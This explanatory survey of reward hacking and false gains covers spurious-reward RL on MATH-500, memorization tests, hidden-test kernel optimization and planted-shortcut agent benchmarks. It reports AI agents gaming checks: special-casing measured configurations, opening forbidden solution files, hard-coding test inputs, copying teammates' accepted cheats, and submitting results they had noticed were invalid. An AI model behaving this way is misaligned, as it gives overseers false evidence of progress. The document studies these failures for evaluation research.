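Neural networks tend to learn simple patterns first. In *SGD on Neural Networks Learns Functions of Increasing Complexity*, Kalimeris, Kaplun and colleagues (2019) found that a simple linear classifier could account for almost all of a network's improvement in the first passes through the data. So if a simple feature such as length raises the reward, a model is likely to pick it up early.

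Longer answers accounted for a large part of the gains in early work on training from human preferences. Singhal, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, found that in three settings the reward rose mostly because the answers got longer. Training with a reward for length alone reproduced most of the improvement on their later evaluations. Some of this improvement may have been real, since longer answers can be better. But if the judge also favors longer answers, the trusted score can't distinguish real improvement from the effect of that preference.

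The work on direct alignment methods supports the idea that this happens early. Length mattered more for smaller models and for models that training had kept close to their starting behaviour. Correcting for length did not stop the later decline and may have made it worse, so length was not the only flaw training could exploit.

In training for mathematical reasoning, the equivalent of length is often the format of the answer. For instance, a grading program may count a correct answer as wrong if it isn't inside a box command. A model that learns to use the box will score higher without getting any better at mathematics.

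### Large gains from a coin toss

Many developers train models on mathematics by rewarding each answer that matches the known solution. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) replaced this reward with progressively worse ones. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialized in mathematics, and tested it on MATH-500, a public set of 500 problems. The model scored 49.4% before this training.

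| What earned the reward | Gain on MATH-500, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The original model's most common answer | 27.1 |
| A wrong answer that the original model often gave | 24.1 |
| A coin toss | 21.4 |
| Any answer in a box | 13.8 |

All of these rewards brought a large improvement within the first 50 of 300 training steps, although the coin toss took longer to reach its full effect. A coin toss has no weakness for a model to exploit, so the score that could mislead was the MATH-500 result, which researchers use as a proxy for mathematical ability when judging a training method.

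Other tests suggested that something was wrong with this proxy. Llama models and the Allen Institute for AI's OLMo models gained little from the worthless rewards, and some got worse. The Qwen model's gains also depended on the age of the test. The coin toss added 10.2 points on the 2024 AIME, a yearly American mathematics contest. On the 2025 contest, whose problems were written after the model's training data ended, none of the rewards other than correct answers added more than 4.5. The two contests are similar in kind, which makes the comparison fairly clean, but each has only 30 problems, so one problem is worth more than three points.

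Shao and colleagues suggested that training had brought out a habit the model already had. Before training, it wrote Python code as part of its reasoning in 65% of its answers, although it could not run the code and had to guess the output. It was right in 61% of those answers and in 28% of the rest. After training on worthless rewards, it used code in more than 90% of its answers. Across the rewards, problems on which the model switched from plain language to code accounted for 58% of the gain.

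They tested this idea by directly changing whether the model used Python. Forcing it to begin with "Let's solve this using Python" raised its score by 15 points without any training. The same opening cut the score of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct from 36.8% to 15.2%. When they rewarded only boxed answers without Python, the gain from rewarding boxes disappeared. But the gain from rewarding wrong answers remained on MATH-500 under the same restriction, so Python use can't be the whole explanation.

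The starting score was also suspiciously easy to raise. The team's later post, *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, reported that adding an irrelevant piece of text to the prompt raised the MATH-500 score by 19.4 points, almost as much as 300 steps of training with coin-toss rewards. Much of what looked like learning may have been recovery from a bad prompt. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu objected that the baselines in several papers of this kind were too low.

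### Testing for memorized answers

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, proposed leakage as another explanation. MATH-500 had been on the internet for years, so the Qwen models might have seen its problems and solutions during their original training.

They test whether a model has already seen a problem by giving it the first 60% of the text and letting it continue. A model that has never seen the problem should rarely reproduce the rest word for word or give the right answer.

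Given only the start of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed the text exactly for 54.6% of the problems and answered 53.6% correctly. The figures for Llama-3.1-8B were 3.8% and 2.4%. In one example, the prompt ended at "For how many positive integers n > 1 is", and a general-purpose Qwen model supplied the missing condition about powers of 2 and then the right answer. On problems from LiveMathBench, a benchmark released after the model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed none exactly and answered 2% correctly. It completed a fifth of the 2024 AIME problems and none of the 2025 ones, which matches the difference in gains between the two contests.

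This is strong evidence that the model had memorized much of the test. It doesn't establish how much of the gain came from memory, because a model can recognize a problem and still solve it by reasoning. Wu and colleagues also found that format had a large effect. The standard chat template, the fixed wrapping around a user's question, lowered the original model's score, and much of the apparent gain from training only returned the score to its level without the template.

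For a test that nobody could have memorized, they built RandomCalculation, a generator of arithmetic expressions. It combines whole numbers up to 100, and fractions, squares and cubes made from them, in up to 20 steps. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 700 problems of a given length and tested it on 300 others. The answers often have many decimals, and a model that had to match them exactly would almost never earn a reward. The "correct" reward was therefore graded. For a model's answer $a$ and the true answer $b$, it was

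$$r = 1 - 0.5\,\min(|a-b|,\,1) - 0.5\,\min\!\left(\frac{|a-b|}{|b|+\epsilon},\,1\right),$$

where $\epsilon$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero.

With this reward, the model improved steadily and ended above the best of 16 attempts by the original model. With random rewards, training was erratic and produced small gains on five-step problems, which Wu and colleagues attribute to format. Those gains faded on ten-step problems. When only wrong answers were rewarded, performance quickly collapsed. The worthless rewards could therefore be recognized early in training on fresh arithmetic, whereas on MATH-500 they had looked nearly as good as correct ones.

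Wu and colleagues concluded that leakage was the main cause of the MATH-500 gains. But besides being fresh, RandomCalculation is a different task from MATH-500. The model had much more room to improve on it, and the correct reward gave graded feedback while the random one was all or nothing. *Mirage or Method?*, another study of these effects, found that they depend on how well the original model already handles the task, measured by whether it succeeds at least once in several attempts. A random reward might therefore fail on long calculations, with or without leakage, because the model had no useful behavior there to strengthen.

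### How a random reward could change anything

The effects of rewarding answers by coin toss might not cancel out, even though right and wrong answers are equally likely to be rewarded. Shao and colleagues and Wu and colleagues both explained this by a detail of the training method, GRPO.

GRPO has the model write a group of answers to each problem. An answer's *advantage*, $A$, is its reward compared with the group's average, so it is positive for answers that did better than average and negative for the rest. Training then raises the probability of each token (a word or piece of a word) in answers with a positive $A$ and lowers it in the others. To stop any single update from going too far, the method limits the ratio $r$ between a token's new and old probability. For each token it maximizes

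$$\min\bigl(rA,\ \text{clip}(r,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A\bigr),$$

where "clip" replaces any $r$ outside the range with the nearest end of the range. A typical $\varepsilon$ is 0.2.

While a token's $r$ stays between 0.8 and 1.2, random pushes up and down cancel on average. Above 1.2, only downward pushes have an effect, so $r$ drifts back down. Below 0.8, only upward pushes have an effect, so $r$ drifts back up.

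A token with a probability of 0.85 has an upper limit of $0.85 \times 1.2 = 1.02$. No probability can exceed 1, so the token never reaches that limit and never drifts back down. It can still fall below its lower limit of 0.68, and then it drifts up. Over many updates, a token that was already very likely becomes even more likely. A token with a probability of 0.5 can reach either of its limits, 0.4 and 0.6, and has no overall drift.

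On a memorized problem, the tokens of the correct answer are already likely. According to Wu and colleagues, the original model lacked the expected answer format, and once training supplied it, the model produced the memorized answers and its score jumped. In ten-step arithmetic, typical tokens had a probability of about 0.5, so there was nothing to amplify. The same drift toward likely tokens would also strengthen a habit of writing Python, or a confident mistake. So even if the mechanism is right, it doesn't establish whether the model was recalling answers or using a skill.

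Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, doubt that the mechanism matters much. In their runs with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the limit affected at most 0.2% of tokens, and they calculated that it contributed at least 17 times less than the ordinary training signal. Removing the limit often improved the results, whereas Shao and colleagues had found no reliable gain without it, although some of their runs did well by chance. Oertell, Zhan and colleagues found that GRPO with random rewards could raise or lower a model's reasoning scores considerably, while two other training methods left them flat. If much of a single run's outcome is due to chance, these results conflict less than they seem to.

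Chen and colleagues offer an explanation based on how accurate the model already is. Suppose $n_c$ of the $G$ answers in a group are correct. A correct reward would push towards those answers with a total strength of $n_c(G-n_c)/G$, and a coin-toss reward loses some of that push. The expected loss is smaller when most answers are already correct. With 16 answers, it is 4 when half are correct and 1.75 when 14 are.

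This can explain why accurate models fluctuate less in training, but not why they improve. The expected loss is $n_c(G-n_c)/G$, which equals the push that a correct reward would have given, so on average no push toward correct answers remains.

Their experiments do show the effect in a model other than Qwen. With the limit removed, a Llama model that had learned from a stronger reasoning model went from 65.6% to 76.6% on MATH-500 in 100 steps of random rewards, before training broke down at around step 150. Chen and colleagues take this as evidence that leakage doesn't explain the gain, and add that a smaller Qwen model with possible leakage gained less. However, they also report that both the original Llama model and its teacher show signs of having seen MATH-500. The smaller model's result suggests that leakage is not always enough to produce the gain, but the experiment can't rule out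 that leakage contributed.

### Looking inside the model

Yan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, looked for direct signs of recall in the Qwen model. They tracked perplexity, a measure of how unexpected a text is to a model, at 0, 50, 100 and 150 steps of training on wrong answers. On MATH-500, the perplexity of the correct answers fell steadily, while the perplexity of the full text, problem and answer together, rose. The model was getting better at producing these particular answers even as it got worse at predicting mathematical text in general. In Llama and OLMo models, both perplexities rose.

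They then traced the effect to layers 18 to 20. Restoring part of the original weights in those layers lowered accuracy on supposedly leaked MATH-500 questions from 98% to 86%. It barely affected questions the model had answered correctly all along and made no difference on LiveMathBench.

This is good evidence that recall contributes to the gain, but weaker evidence of how much. Yan and colleagues counted a question as leaked if the model got it wrong before training and right afterwards. Some of those changes will have been lucky, and almost any disturbance could undo them. In fact, the original model got 78% of these questions right in the later experiment. A more selective version of the intervention, which acted only when a detector found signs of recall, flagged 79 of 128 newly correct MATH-500 answers but overturned only 19. It flagged none of the 100 LiveMathBench questions.

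The model also improved slightly on LiveMathBench, and on the same questions whether the reward was correct, wrong or random. Recall doesn't explain this result. Yan and colleagues suggest that training standardized how the model set out its solutions and brought out abilities it already had.

### Dormant skill

In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) studied this possibility using newly generated arithmetic word problems, which the model couldn't have memorized. They took versions of the 7-billion-parameter model OLMo-2 saved at different points in its original training and trained each for 500 steps with either correct or random rewards.

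An early version gained less than one percentage point with either correct or random rewards. A version from the end of the main training phase started at 2.5% and gained an average of 79.5 points with correct rewards, but only 4.3 with random ones. The next version had begun a further training phase on selected, more task-focused data. It started at 13.5% and gained an average of 26.8 points with random rewards. Mao and colleagues call these three stages dormant, receptive and autodidactic.

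The last result varied widely across runs and versions. Four of the eight runs reached between 59% and 77.5% and accounted for most of the average gain. Among twelve versions from this later phase, the average effect of random rewards ranged from a loss of 11.8 points to the gain of 26.8, and only three gained more than 10 points.

A second experiment tested Chen and colleagues' explanation. Mao and colleagues trained two versions of the model on exactly the same stored answers and random rewards. With one set of answers, the later version gained 13.7 points and the earlier version gained 2.9. With the other set, they gained 4.5 and 0.6. The accuracy of the answers can't explain this difference, so it must come from something in the starting model.

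One experiment replaced the training questions with random tokens and kept only the instruction to solve a mathematics problem and show the reasoning. In the best of 32 runs, accuracy on real problems rose from 20.5% to 68.5%. Without the instruction, accuracy stayed between 14.5% and 23%. Since the training contained no questions that could have prompted memorized answers, it must have changed how the model responds to an instruction to do mathematics.

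Mao and colleagues prove that a random reward gives a model no information about which answers are correct, as long as nobody uses the correct answers to choose among runs. Picking the best of 32 runs by accuracy breaks that condition, so the averages are better evidence. They also concede that the improvement may be shallow. For example, the model may just be choosing each next word more reliably.

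Even a shallow improvement of this kind is real for someone who uses the model with the same prompts, because it carries over to new problems, unlike a memorized answer. But someone who could get the same improvement from a better prompt would have no reason to pay for the training.

The three explanations are compatible. Format explains some of the gain, since prompts alone can produce a similar one. Recall explains some of the gain on old tests, and dormant skill explains some on new ones. *Checking the Checkers* considers the question still open because the studies used different prompts, models and training settings. Shao and colleagues have become more cautious about their result. The 2026 revision of their abstract adds that the random rewards behind such gains "do not reflect genuine capability improvements".

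### The random reward as a placebo

Medical trials give some patients a placebo because patients often get better without an effective drug. A random reward can serve as a similar control when testing a training method. The model, data and number of steps stay the same, and only the information in the reward is removed. Shao and colleagues recommend using random and format-only rewards as routine baselines and testing on several model families.

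On MATH-500, correct rewards beat random rewards by 7.7 points. That gap understates how much mathematics the correct rewards taught the model, because MATH-500 was a poor test for telling the two kinds of training apart. With correct rewards, the model's use of Python rose and then fell as it got better at reasoning in plain language, which did not happen with random rewards. Only correct rewards produced lasting gains on fresh arithmetic problems.

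The size of the placebo effect also varies. It was 4 points for one version of OLMo-2 and 27 for the next, so a placebo run on one model can't replace a run on another. Even on the same model, scores may rise sharply in half the runs and barely change in the others. A single placebo run could therefore make a useless training method look good or a useful one look worthless.

### When the trusted score is wrong

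If a model improves when its rewards are assigned at random, the improvement can't come from information in the rewards about the right answers. When the gold score falls while the proxy score rises, optimizing against the proxy has made the trained model worse, as measured by the gold model.

The gold model is itself a proxy. In the riddle about holes and water, the best of 30,000 answers was a long sentence about a pothole. The gold model scored it 0.55, higher than "A sponge", so an experiment with this model would record the change from sponge to pothole as an improvement. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their set-up measures only the gap between the proxy and the gold model, not the gap between the gold model and what people want. Human judges would not have removed the second gap either. In an earlier experiment that Gao and colleagues cite, a robot hand trained on human feedback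 learned only to look as if it was grasping a ball.

MATH-500 also failed as a held-out test. It was held out by the usual definition, since researchers trained on other problems and tested on it, but its problems were already in the model's original training data. The only sign of this in the scores was that rewarding answers at random raised them almost as much as rewarding correct answers, and researchers could see that only by training with random rewards.

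## Experiments with hidden tests and planted shortcuts

Researchers can avoid the problem that spoiled MATH-500 by writing a new test and keeping it hidden until the optimization ends. They can also plant a shortcut in a task, so that they know in advance what a false gain looks like, and count how many AI systems take it.

### One hidden case per kernel

Gallego's kernel experiment used hidden tests. A graphics processor runs thousands of copies of a kernel at once, each on its own piece of the data. A kernel's speed depends on details such as how the copies share memory, and a method that suits one size of input may be slow on another. Gallego gave Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 a working kernel for each of 22 tasks, 10 from scientific computing and 12 from cryptography. Each model tried to speed up the kernels in the keep-the-better loop.

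The harness timed every new version on a few configurations, usually three. A configuration is a combination of input size and other settings. Let $f_1$, $f_2$ and $f_3$ be the speeds on the three, as fractions of the most the hardware can sustain. The score was

$$S = (f_1 f_2 f_3)^{1/3}$$

if all the answers were correct, and zero otherwise. One more configuration stayed hidden until the search was over. Sometimes it was just a new size, but often it was a bigger change, such as a different number system.

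In 53 of the 65 completed runs, the final kernel was at least 5% faster in-sample than the original. In 16 of those 53, or 30%, it failed to gain 5% on the hidden configuration. With so few runs, the 95% confidence interval for that share is wide, from about 20% to 44%.

| Reason for the failure | Number | Example | Speedup in-sample | Speedup on hidden case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tuned only the measured case | 9 | Fourier transform, GPT-5.5 | 2.95 | 0.23 |
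| Wrong on untested inputs | 2 | Random sampling, Opus 4.7 | 10.6 | wrong answers |
| Overfitted the measured sizes or data | 3 | Model of a magnet, Opus 4.7 | 1.13 | 0.94 |
| Benign | 2 | Number-theoretic transform, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.40 | 1.01 |

The sampling kernel had separate code for problems with 8, 16 and 32 dimensions. It treated all other problems as if they had 32, including the hidden case, which had 24. The magnet kernel was 4% slower than the original on both of the larger grids in the visible test. The loop still kept it because it was much faster on the smallest grid, and a relative gain on any test case raises $S$.

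All nine kernels tuned only for the measured case also gave correct answers on the hidden one, so a hidden test of correctness alone would have passed them. Eight of them were slower than the original on the hidden case.

### How one kernel's scores came apart

The sumcheck protocol is a cryptographic method for verifying a huge sum without adding it all up. In Gallego's version of the task, the kernel multiplies matching entries from $d$ tables and adds up the products. The kernel reads $d$ as a setting when it runs. The value was 2 in every visible configuration and 3 in the hidden one, which also used a different number system.

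The visible and hidden scores diverged at iteration 4, when Opus 4.7 added a separate path for $d = 2$, which it called "the benchmark case". With two tables, the kernel needs only three multiplications for each pair of entries and no loop. The visible score rose, so the harness kept the new version. All other values of $d$ still used the general code. No visible configuration ran that code, so improving it could not raise the visible score. The final kernel ran 8.14 times as fast as the original on the visible configurations and 0.90 times as fast on the hidden one.

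The task description prohibited hard-coding settings. The kernel technically met this rule because it read $d$ each time before checking whether it was 2.

GPT-5.5 achieved a larger in-sample gain of 10.1 times on the same task, and its kernel was still 4.28 times as fast on the hidden case.

### Large gains that survived

The largest speedup in the study, on a task called logup_gkr, was mostly real. The task is part of a method for proving that every value in a long list also appears in a given table. It requires many divisions in modular arithmetic, and a known trick replaces most of them with multiplications. GPT-5.5's kernel ran 46.0 times as fast as the original in-sample and 27.2 times as fast on the hidden case, which used a different number system. Opus 4.7's kernel ran 44.0 times as fast in-sample but only 4.8 times as fast on the hidden case.

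Gemini's kernel for this task, with an in-sample speedup of 36.5, gave wrong answers on the hidden case because one constant was off by 5 units in about 8.6 billion. GPT-5.5 had written the same constant correctly. Neither model had received feedback on that part of its code, so no one could tell from the visible scores which of these huge gains was sound.

More generally, the size of a gain was a poor guide to whether it was real. Among the 12 cryptographic tasks, 14 gains were fivefold or more, and 4 of them (29%) failed on the hidden case. Of the 18 smaller gains, 5 (28%) failed. Some kernels contained special code for a hidden case that the task description had disclosed. If those are also counted as false, the totals rise to 7 of the 14 large gains (50%) and 6 of the 18 smaller ones (33%), a difference that a few kernels could reverse.

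Timing does not separate the two kinds of gain either. In the cryptographic runs, most of the in-sample gain came with the first few versions that the loop kept, whether or not the gain later survived.

### Removing the disclosure

Three of the cryptographic task descriptions had accidentally disclosed the hidden configuration. To measure the effect, Gallego reran those tasks with each of the three models, once with the original description and once with the details that identified the hidden case removed.

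With the original descriptions, four of the nine final kernels contained a special path for the disclosed case. All four paths disappeared with the edited descriptions. One other kernel included code for the hidden case, although the description did not mention it. That code handled a width from a public standard, which could have been in GPT-5.5's training data. The kernel also ran fast at every width, so Gallego counts it as harmless.

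The number of kernels that passed the hidden test rose only from seven to eight out of nine. On two of the tasks, the hidden case was so similar to the visible ones that general code achieved speedups of 10 to 20 times, and the special paths there had been unnecessary.

Unlike in the other tasks, the hidden case in the third task required different arithmetic. On that case, GPT-5.5's kernel ran 2.31 times as fast as the original when the description disclosed the case, and 0.68 times as fast when it did not. Gallego takes this as a sign that disclosure had concealed a failure to generalize. But the other two models did better without the disclosure. Gemini's kernel went from 0.54 to 2.17 times the original speed, and Opus's went from wrong answers to 2.29 times, although neither model had written a special path when the case was disclosed. When single runs vary this much, one pair of runs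 can't establish how much of GPT-5.5's slowdown came from removing the disclosure. The evidence that disclosure led models to write the special paths is firmer.

### Limits of the kernel results

Gallego used one chip, an Apple M1 Pro, and ran each pair of task and model once, except for three Opus runs that were repeated. In one repeat, a kernel that had transferred well did so again. In the sumcheck repeat, the gap returned, with a speedup of 5.3 times in-sample and 0.89 times on the hidden case. The cause was different this time, because the model had sped up the arithmetic only for the visible number system. In the third repeat, none of the ten new versions beat the original, so the in-sample gain did not recur.

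Classifying the reasons for failure also involves judgement. An AI model sorted the cases, and Gallego reviewed the results. A second AI grader, which was not shown the first one's answers, gave the same reason for 15 of 21 kernels. On the simpler question of whether a kernel had exploited the test at all, the two graders agreed on 18.

Some specialists would also dispute Gallego's standard. *KernelBench-Verified* treats tuning a kernel to known input sizes as legitimate because programmers do it all the time, so its hidden tests change the values in the data but not the sizes. Several of Gallego's nine kernels would be acceptable under that rule. But Gallego's tasks required code that works for any setting, so the stricter standard is reasonable there.

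In larger programs, a gap between visible and hidden tests is harder to interpret. In *SpecBench*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) had AI agents write whole systems, from a small file reader to an operating-system kernel. The visible tests checked features one at a time, and the hidden tests combined them. Nearly every agent passed nearly all the visible tests. The gap at the 90th percentile grew by about 27 percentage points for each tenfold increase in program size, and further rounds of search did not remove it.

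Zhao and colleagues call this gap reward hacking, and some of it certainly was. One agent's compiler was really a 2,900-line table of memorized test inputs. But a gap can also arise when an honest programmer's features fail to work together, and weaker models had larger gaps, as one would expect if many of the failures were ordinary bugs. *Countdown-Code* (2026), another study of models that exploit tests, makes the same reservation and counts a program as exploiting the tests only if it copies values from them or returns fixed answers.

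### Shortcuts planted in data

Researchers can more easily tell exploitation from bad luck or incompetence if they plant the shortcut themselves. *BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026) plants shortcuts in the data of three artificial prediction tasks. An agent (here a model that can edit files and run programs) receives a training set and a public test set, and repeatedly edits a prediction program to improve the program's score on the public set. The researchers then score the program on a hidden set that lacks the shortcut.

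In the first task, the rows of data come from recurring sources, such as users or devices. The value to predict for a row from source $e$ is

$$y = \beta^\top x + b_e + \text{noise},$$

where $x$ is a list of 50 measurements, $\beta$ holds the weight of each, and $b_e$ is an offset peculiar to the source. A model can learn $\beta$, but the measurements reveal nothing about the offset. However, the same sources appear in the training set and the public test set, so a program can estimate each offset from the source's training rows. Suppose the offsets have standard deviation 3 and the noise 1. A program that knows only $\beta$ then has a typical error of $\sqrt{9 + 1} \approx 3.2$, while one that also knows the offsets has an error of 1. In the hidden set all the sources are new, and the advantage is gone.

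The second task's training set contains near-copies of the public test rows. In the third, the labels are coin flips, so any score well above 50% comes from fitting the public answers.

Prasad and colleagues tested seven agents, with and without a rule warning against leakage, duplicates and overlapping sources. Two AI judges examined each final program and its hidden score. The table gives the percentage of runs the judges classified as reward hacking.

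| Model | No rule | With the validity rule |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.9 | 73.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 73.9 | 65.0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 67.8 | 62.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 66.1 | 58.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 62.2 | 37.8 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 51.1 | 59.4 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 20.5 | 21.1 |
| All | 60.2 | 54.0 |

Kimi's rate is low partly because it logged no experiments in more than half of its runs. In the other runs, its rate was 46.8%.

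The rule reduced the overall rate by 6.2 percentage points, and most of the reduction came from GPT-5.4. Prasad and colleagues also asked agents to label each experiment as valid or not and briefly justify the label. The rate was 56.3% with this step and 55.6% without it. In most of the runs that both judges flagged, six of the seven agents showed in writing that they had noticed the shortcut. Claude Sonnet 4.6 explicitly questioned its method in about a third of such runs but still submitted the result.

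The kind of shortcut mattered more than the warning. The rate was 82.5% with recurring sources, 72.5% with near-copies and 16.3% with coin-flip labels.

Some of these programs might work well elsewhere. A shop predicting what its existing customers will spend should use each customer's own history, and agents without the validity rule were not told in their instructions that the hidden sources would be new. This excuse is much weaker for the runs with the rule, because the rule listed overlapping sources as a problem. More than half of those runs still exploited a shortcut.

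### Known and unanticipated shortcuts

The writer of a rule can name a shortcut only if they know it exists. In *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, Roth, Bercovich and Efroni (2026) measured how much this knowledge helps. They added a folder containing the solution and the tests to each of 89 programming and system tasks that agents carry out through a command line. File monitors recorded every access to the planted files, so they could count accesses without a judge. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) had introduced the approach in simpler, game-like settings.

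Each model worked on every task under five sets of instructions that differed by at most one short passage. The table shows the percentage of runs in which each model opened the planted files.

| Model | No warning | General warning | Hint of a leak | "Do not access" solutions or tests | Folder named and forbidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 34.5 | 15.9 | 5.7 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.7 | 17.4 | 2.3 | 1.1 | 0 |
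| Kimi K3 | 22.7 | 11.8 | 2.3 | 0 | 0 |
| GLM-5.2 | 44.9 | 25.0 | 5.7 | 3.4 | 4.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 47.7 | 59.8 | 52.3 | 7.0 | 16.3 |

The general warning asked the agent to avoid any unintended way of solving the task. Roth and colleagues consider this the most realistic condition, because designers rarely know all the flaws in their own tests. The warning roughly halved the rate for four of the models but did not help with Gemini. Forbidding the specific shortcut nearly eliminated its use by those four. In one run, GLM-5.2 still reasoned that it could execute the files in the folder as long as it did not read them, which, like the sumcheck kernel, complied with the wording of the instructions.

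These rates do not measure false gains, because an agent that opened the folder might have solved the task anyway. The note inside explained what the files were for but did not forbid reading them. In one run without a warning, Claude Opus 5 reported that it had used the file and offered to redo the work without it. The monitors missed any shortcut that Roth and colleagues had not planted, so the figures are a lower limit on exploitation of all kinds.

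The timing is some evidence that exploitation starts early. Under the general warning, half of the first accesses occurred in the first quarter of a run. But an agent can easily find a folder in plain view when it first looks through its files, and it might find a flaw that takes skill to discover much later.

### Seeing a colleague's shortcut

Agents increasingly work in groups and build on each other's code, so one agent's shortcut can become another's starting point. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied this in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, counting each agent once per round. Vaid preregistered the experiments, fixing their design and analysis in advance.

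The agents worked on programming problems in which one visible test expected a wrong answer, so a correct program would fail it. The instructions forbade special treatment of test inputs and told agents to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. Passing every test was therefore almost always a false gain.

Of the agents working alone, 7% cheated. In teams that shared a record of their submissions, 33% (133 of 408) cheated in the first round, when the record was still empty. Vaid calls this spontaneous but then traces it to one sentence in the team instructions, which explained that a submission counts as accepted if it passes the visible tests. When agents working alone received that sentence, 44% (30 of 68) cheated. When team agents had an empty record and no such sentence, 6% (4 of 68) cheated, so being in a team did not produce the effect by itself.

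When agents saw an accepted cheat in the record, 94% of them also cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. In a later experiment, Vaid varied the number of planted cheats. With GPT-5.6 Luna, the model used in most of the experiments, one planted cheat raised the cheating rate from 44% to 96%. The rate rose from 9% to 86% with GPT-4.1 and from 17% to 58% with GPT-5.6 Terra. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 trials in which it could see an accepted cheat.

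An accepted cheat could influence an agent by suggesting that cheating is allowed or by showing how to do it, and there is evidence for both. When Vaid added a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance, the rate of cheating fell from 96% to 68%, although the code in the record was the same. But a rejected cheat still shows agents how to cheat. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, and 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them still cheated.

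A warning from an honest teammate helped most if it came before the cheat was accepted. When the record contained an unlabelled cheat, a chat message naming the faulty test and the rule reduced the number of agents that cheated from 54 of 84 to 18. When the record already showed the cheat as accepted, 82% cheated despite the warning.

The influence was fairly local. In networks of 256 agents, where each could see the work of six neighbours, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. When the networks moved on to a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated. Within a single conversation, 70% of agents who had earlier seen an accepted cheat cheated again on a new problem, compared with 32% of those who had not. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39% and 32%.

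Ozer, Akgul and Chakravorty (2026), in *Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?*, found a much smaller average effect in another preregistered experiment. They put 1,260 agents in teams with a scripted colleague. The cheating rate was 66.2% when the colleague announced that it had cheated, 55.7% when it announced that it had reported the faulty test, and 62.9% when it stayed silent.

The averages combine models with very different cheating rates. DeepSeek V4 Pro cheated in 78.3% of trials with a silent colleague, 98.3% with a cheating one and 45.0% with an honest one. Two Claude models never cheated, and GPT-5.6 Sol always did. In 86% of its trials, GPT-5.6 Sol's code passed the faulty test on the first attempt, before the colleague had posted anything. The instructions also differed from Vaid's. They said that three earlier attempts had failed, and they prohibited changing the test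 file but not writing code that handled its inputs as special cases. Because so many agents cheated from the start, a colleague's bad example could not raise the overall rate much.

Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) found in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* that shortcuts also spread from agents that had learned them in training, even when those agents ran on small models and the agents they worked with ran on stronger ones. According to Vaid, Claude Opus 4.7 copied such shortcuts far more often than GPT-5.5 in that study. Later Claude models' good results in the other two experiments may therefore depend on the setting or the version.

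A search loop that shows each agent the current best version closely resembles Vaid's record of accepted work. If that version contains a shortcut, the next agent gets a working example of it and evidence that the harness accepts it.

### From planted to natural shortcuts

In an ordinary project, several things must happen before a shortcut produces a false gain:

$$P(\text{false gain}) = P(\text{exists}) \times P(\text{found} \mid \text{exists}) \times P(\text{used} \mid \text{found}) \times P(\text{pays off} \mid \text{used}).$$

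Planting a shortcut sets the first factor to 1 and usually brings the second close to 1, so these experiments mainly test the third factor, whether an agent uses a shortcut it has found. They are good for comparing conditions because the experimenter can change only a warning or a label and keep everything else the same.

The rates do not carry over well from one kind of shortcut to another. Roth and colleagues ran four of their models on two other tests of the same tendency. The models took the shortcut in 78% to 100% of tasks on ImpossibleBench, the collection of faulty-test problems that Vaid used, but in at most 2% on EvilGenie. Of the four, GLM-5.2 took shortcuts most often in the planted folders and least often on ImpossibleBench.

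The best evidence on the first two factors comes from flaws that nobody planted. In *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (2026), three models tried to pass the checks on 1,860 command-line tasks without doing the work, and they succeeded on 409 (22%). This shows that natural shortcuts are common in such tests. However, the researchers had told the models to look for shortcuts, so a model with ordinary instructions might find fewer.

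Before building their planted tasks, Prasad and colleagues ran small trials in two projects and saw cheating in only one. In the first, five agents used autoresearch, an open-source program that sets strict experimental routines, to try to improve the training of a small language model. None of them visibly cheated, even when the researchers added pressure or set impossible goals. In the second, looser project, the agent had to raise a model's score on a known benchmark. When the researchers removed the rules against specific cheats, the agent cheated in four of five runs, in several cases by training on the test questions.

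An audit of 20 very long programming tasks in *SWE-Marathon* (2026) found attempts at shortcuts in 15 of them, but none of the attempts earned any reward. The attempts used between 5% and 45% as much text as honest work on the same task, which fits the prediction that agents may reach exploits before genuine improvements, at least where the checks are weak enough for an attempt to succeed.

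## Observed runs of automated AI researchers

In 2026 several teams gave AI agents a research problem and a few days to raise a score on it, then tested the agents' best ideas in other settings. The teams planted no shortcuts, so these projects are closer to ordinary practice than the experiments with planted files and faulty tests. They are also harder to interpret, because nobody knew in advance which gains would be false.

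### A weak teacher and a strong student

People who train AI systems mostly rely on being able to recognize a good answer. They may lose that ability as the systems improve, so some researchers study a small-scale version of the problem called *weak-to-strong supervision*. A weak model labels some examples, making mistakes, and a stronger model trains on those labels. In the worst case the stronger model only learns to imitate the weak one, but ideally it uses what it already knows to answer correctly even where the labels are wrong.

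The measure of success is the *performance gap recovered*, or PGR:

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{s - s_{\text{weak}}}{s_{\text{strong}} - s_{\text{weak}}}.$$

Here $s$ is the student's score after learning from the weak teacher, $s_{\text{weak}}$ is the teacher's own score, and $s_{\text{strong}}$ is the student's score after learning from correct labels. If the teacher scores 60%, and the student scores 75% with the teacher's labels and 80% with correct ones, the PGR is 0.75.

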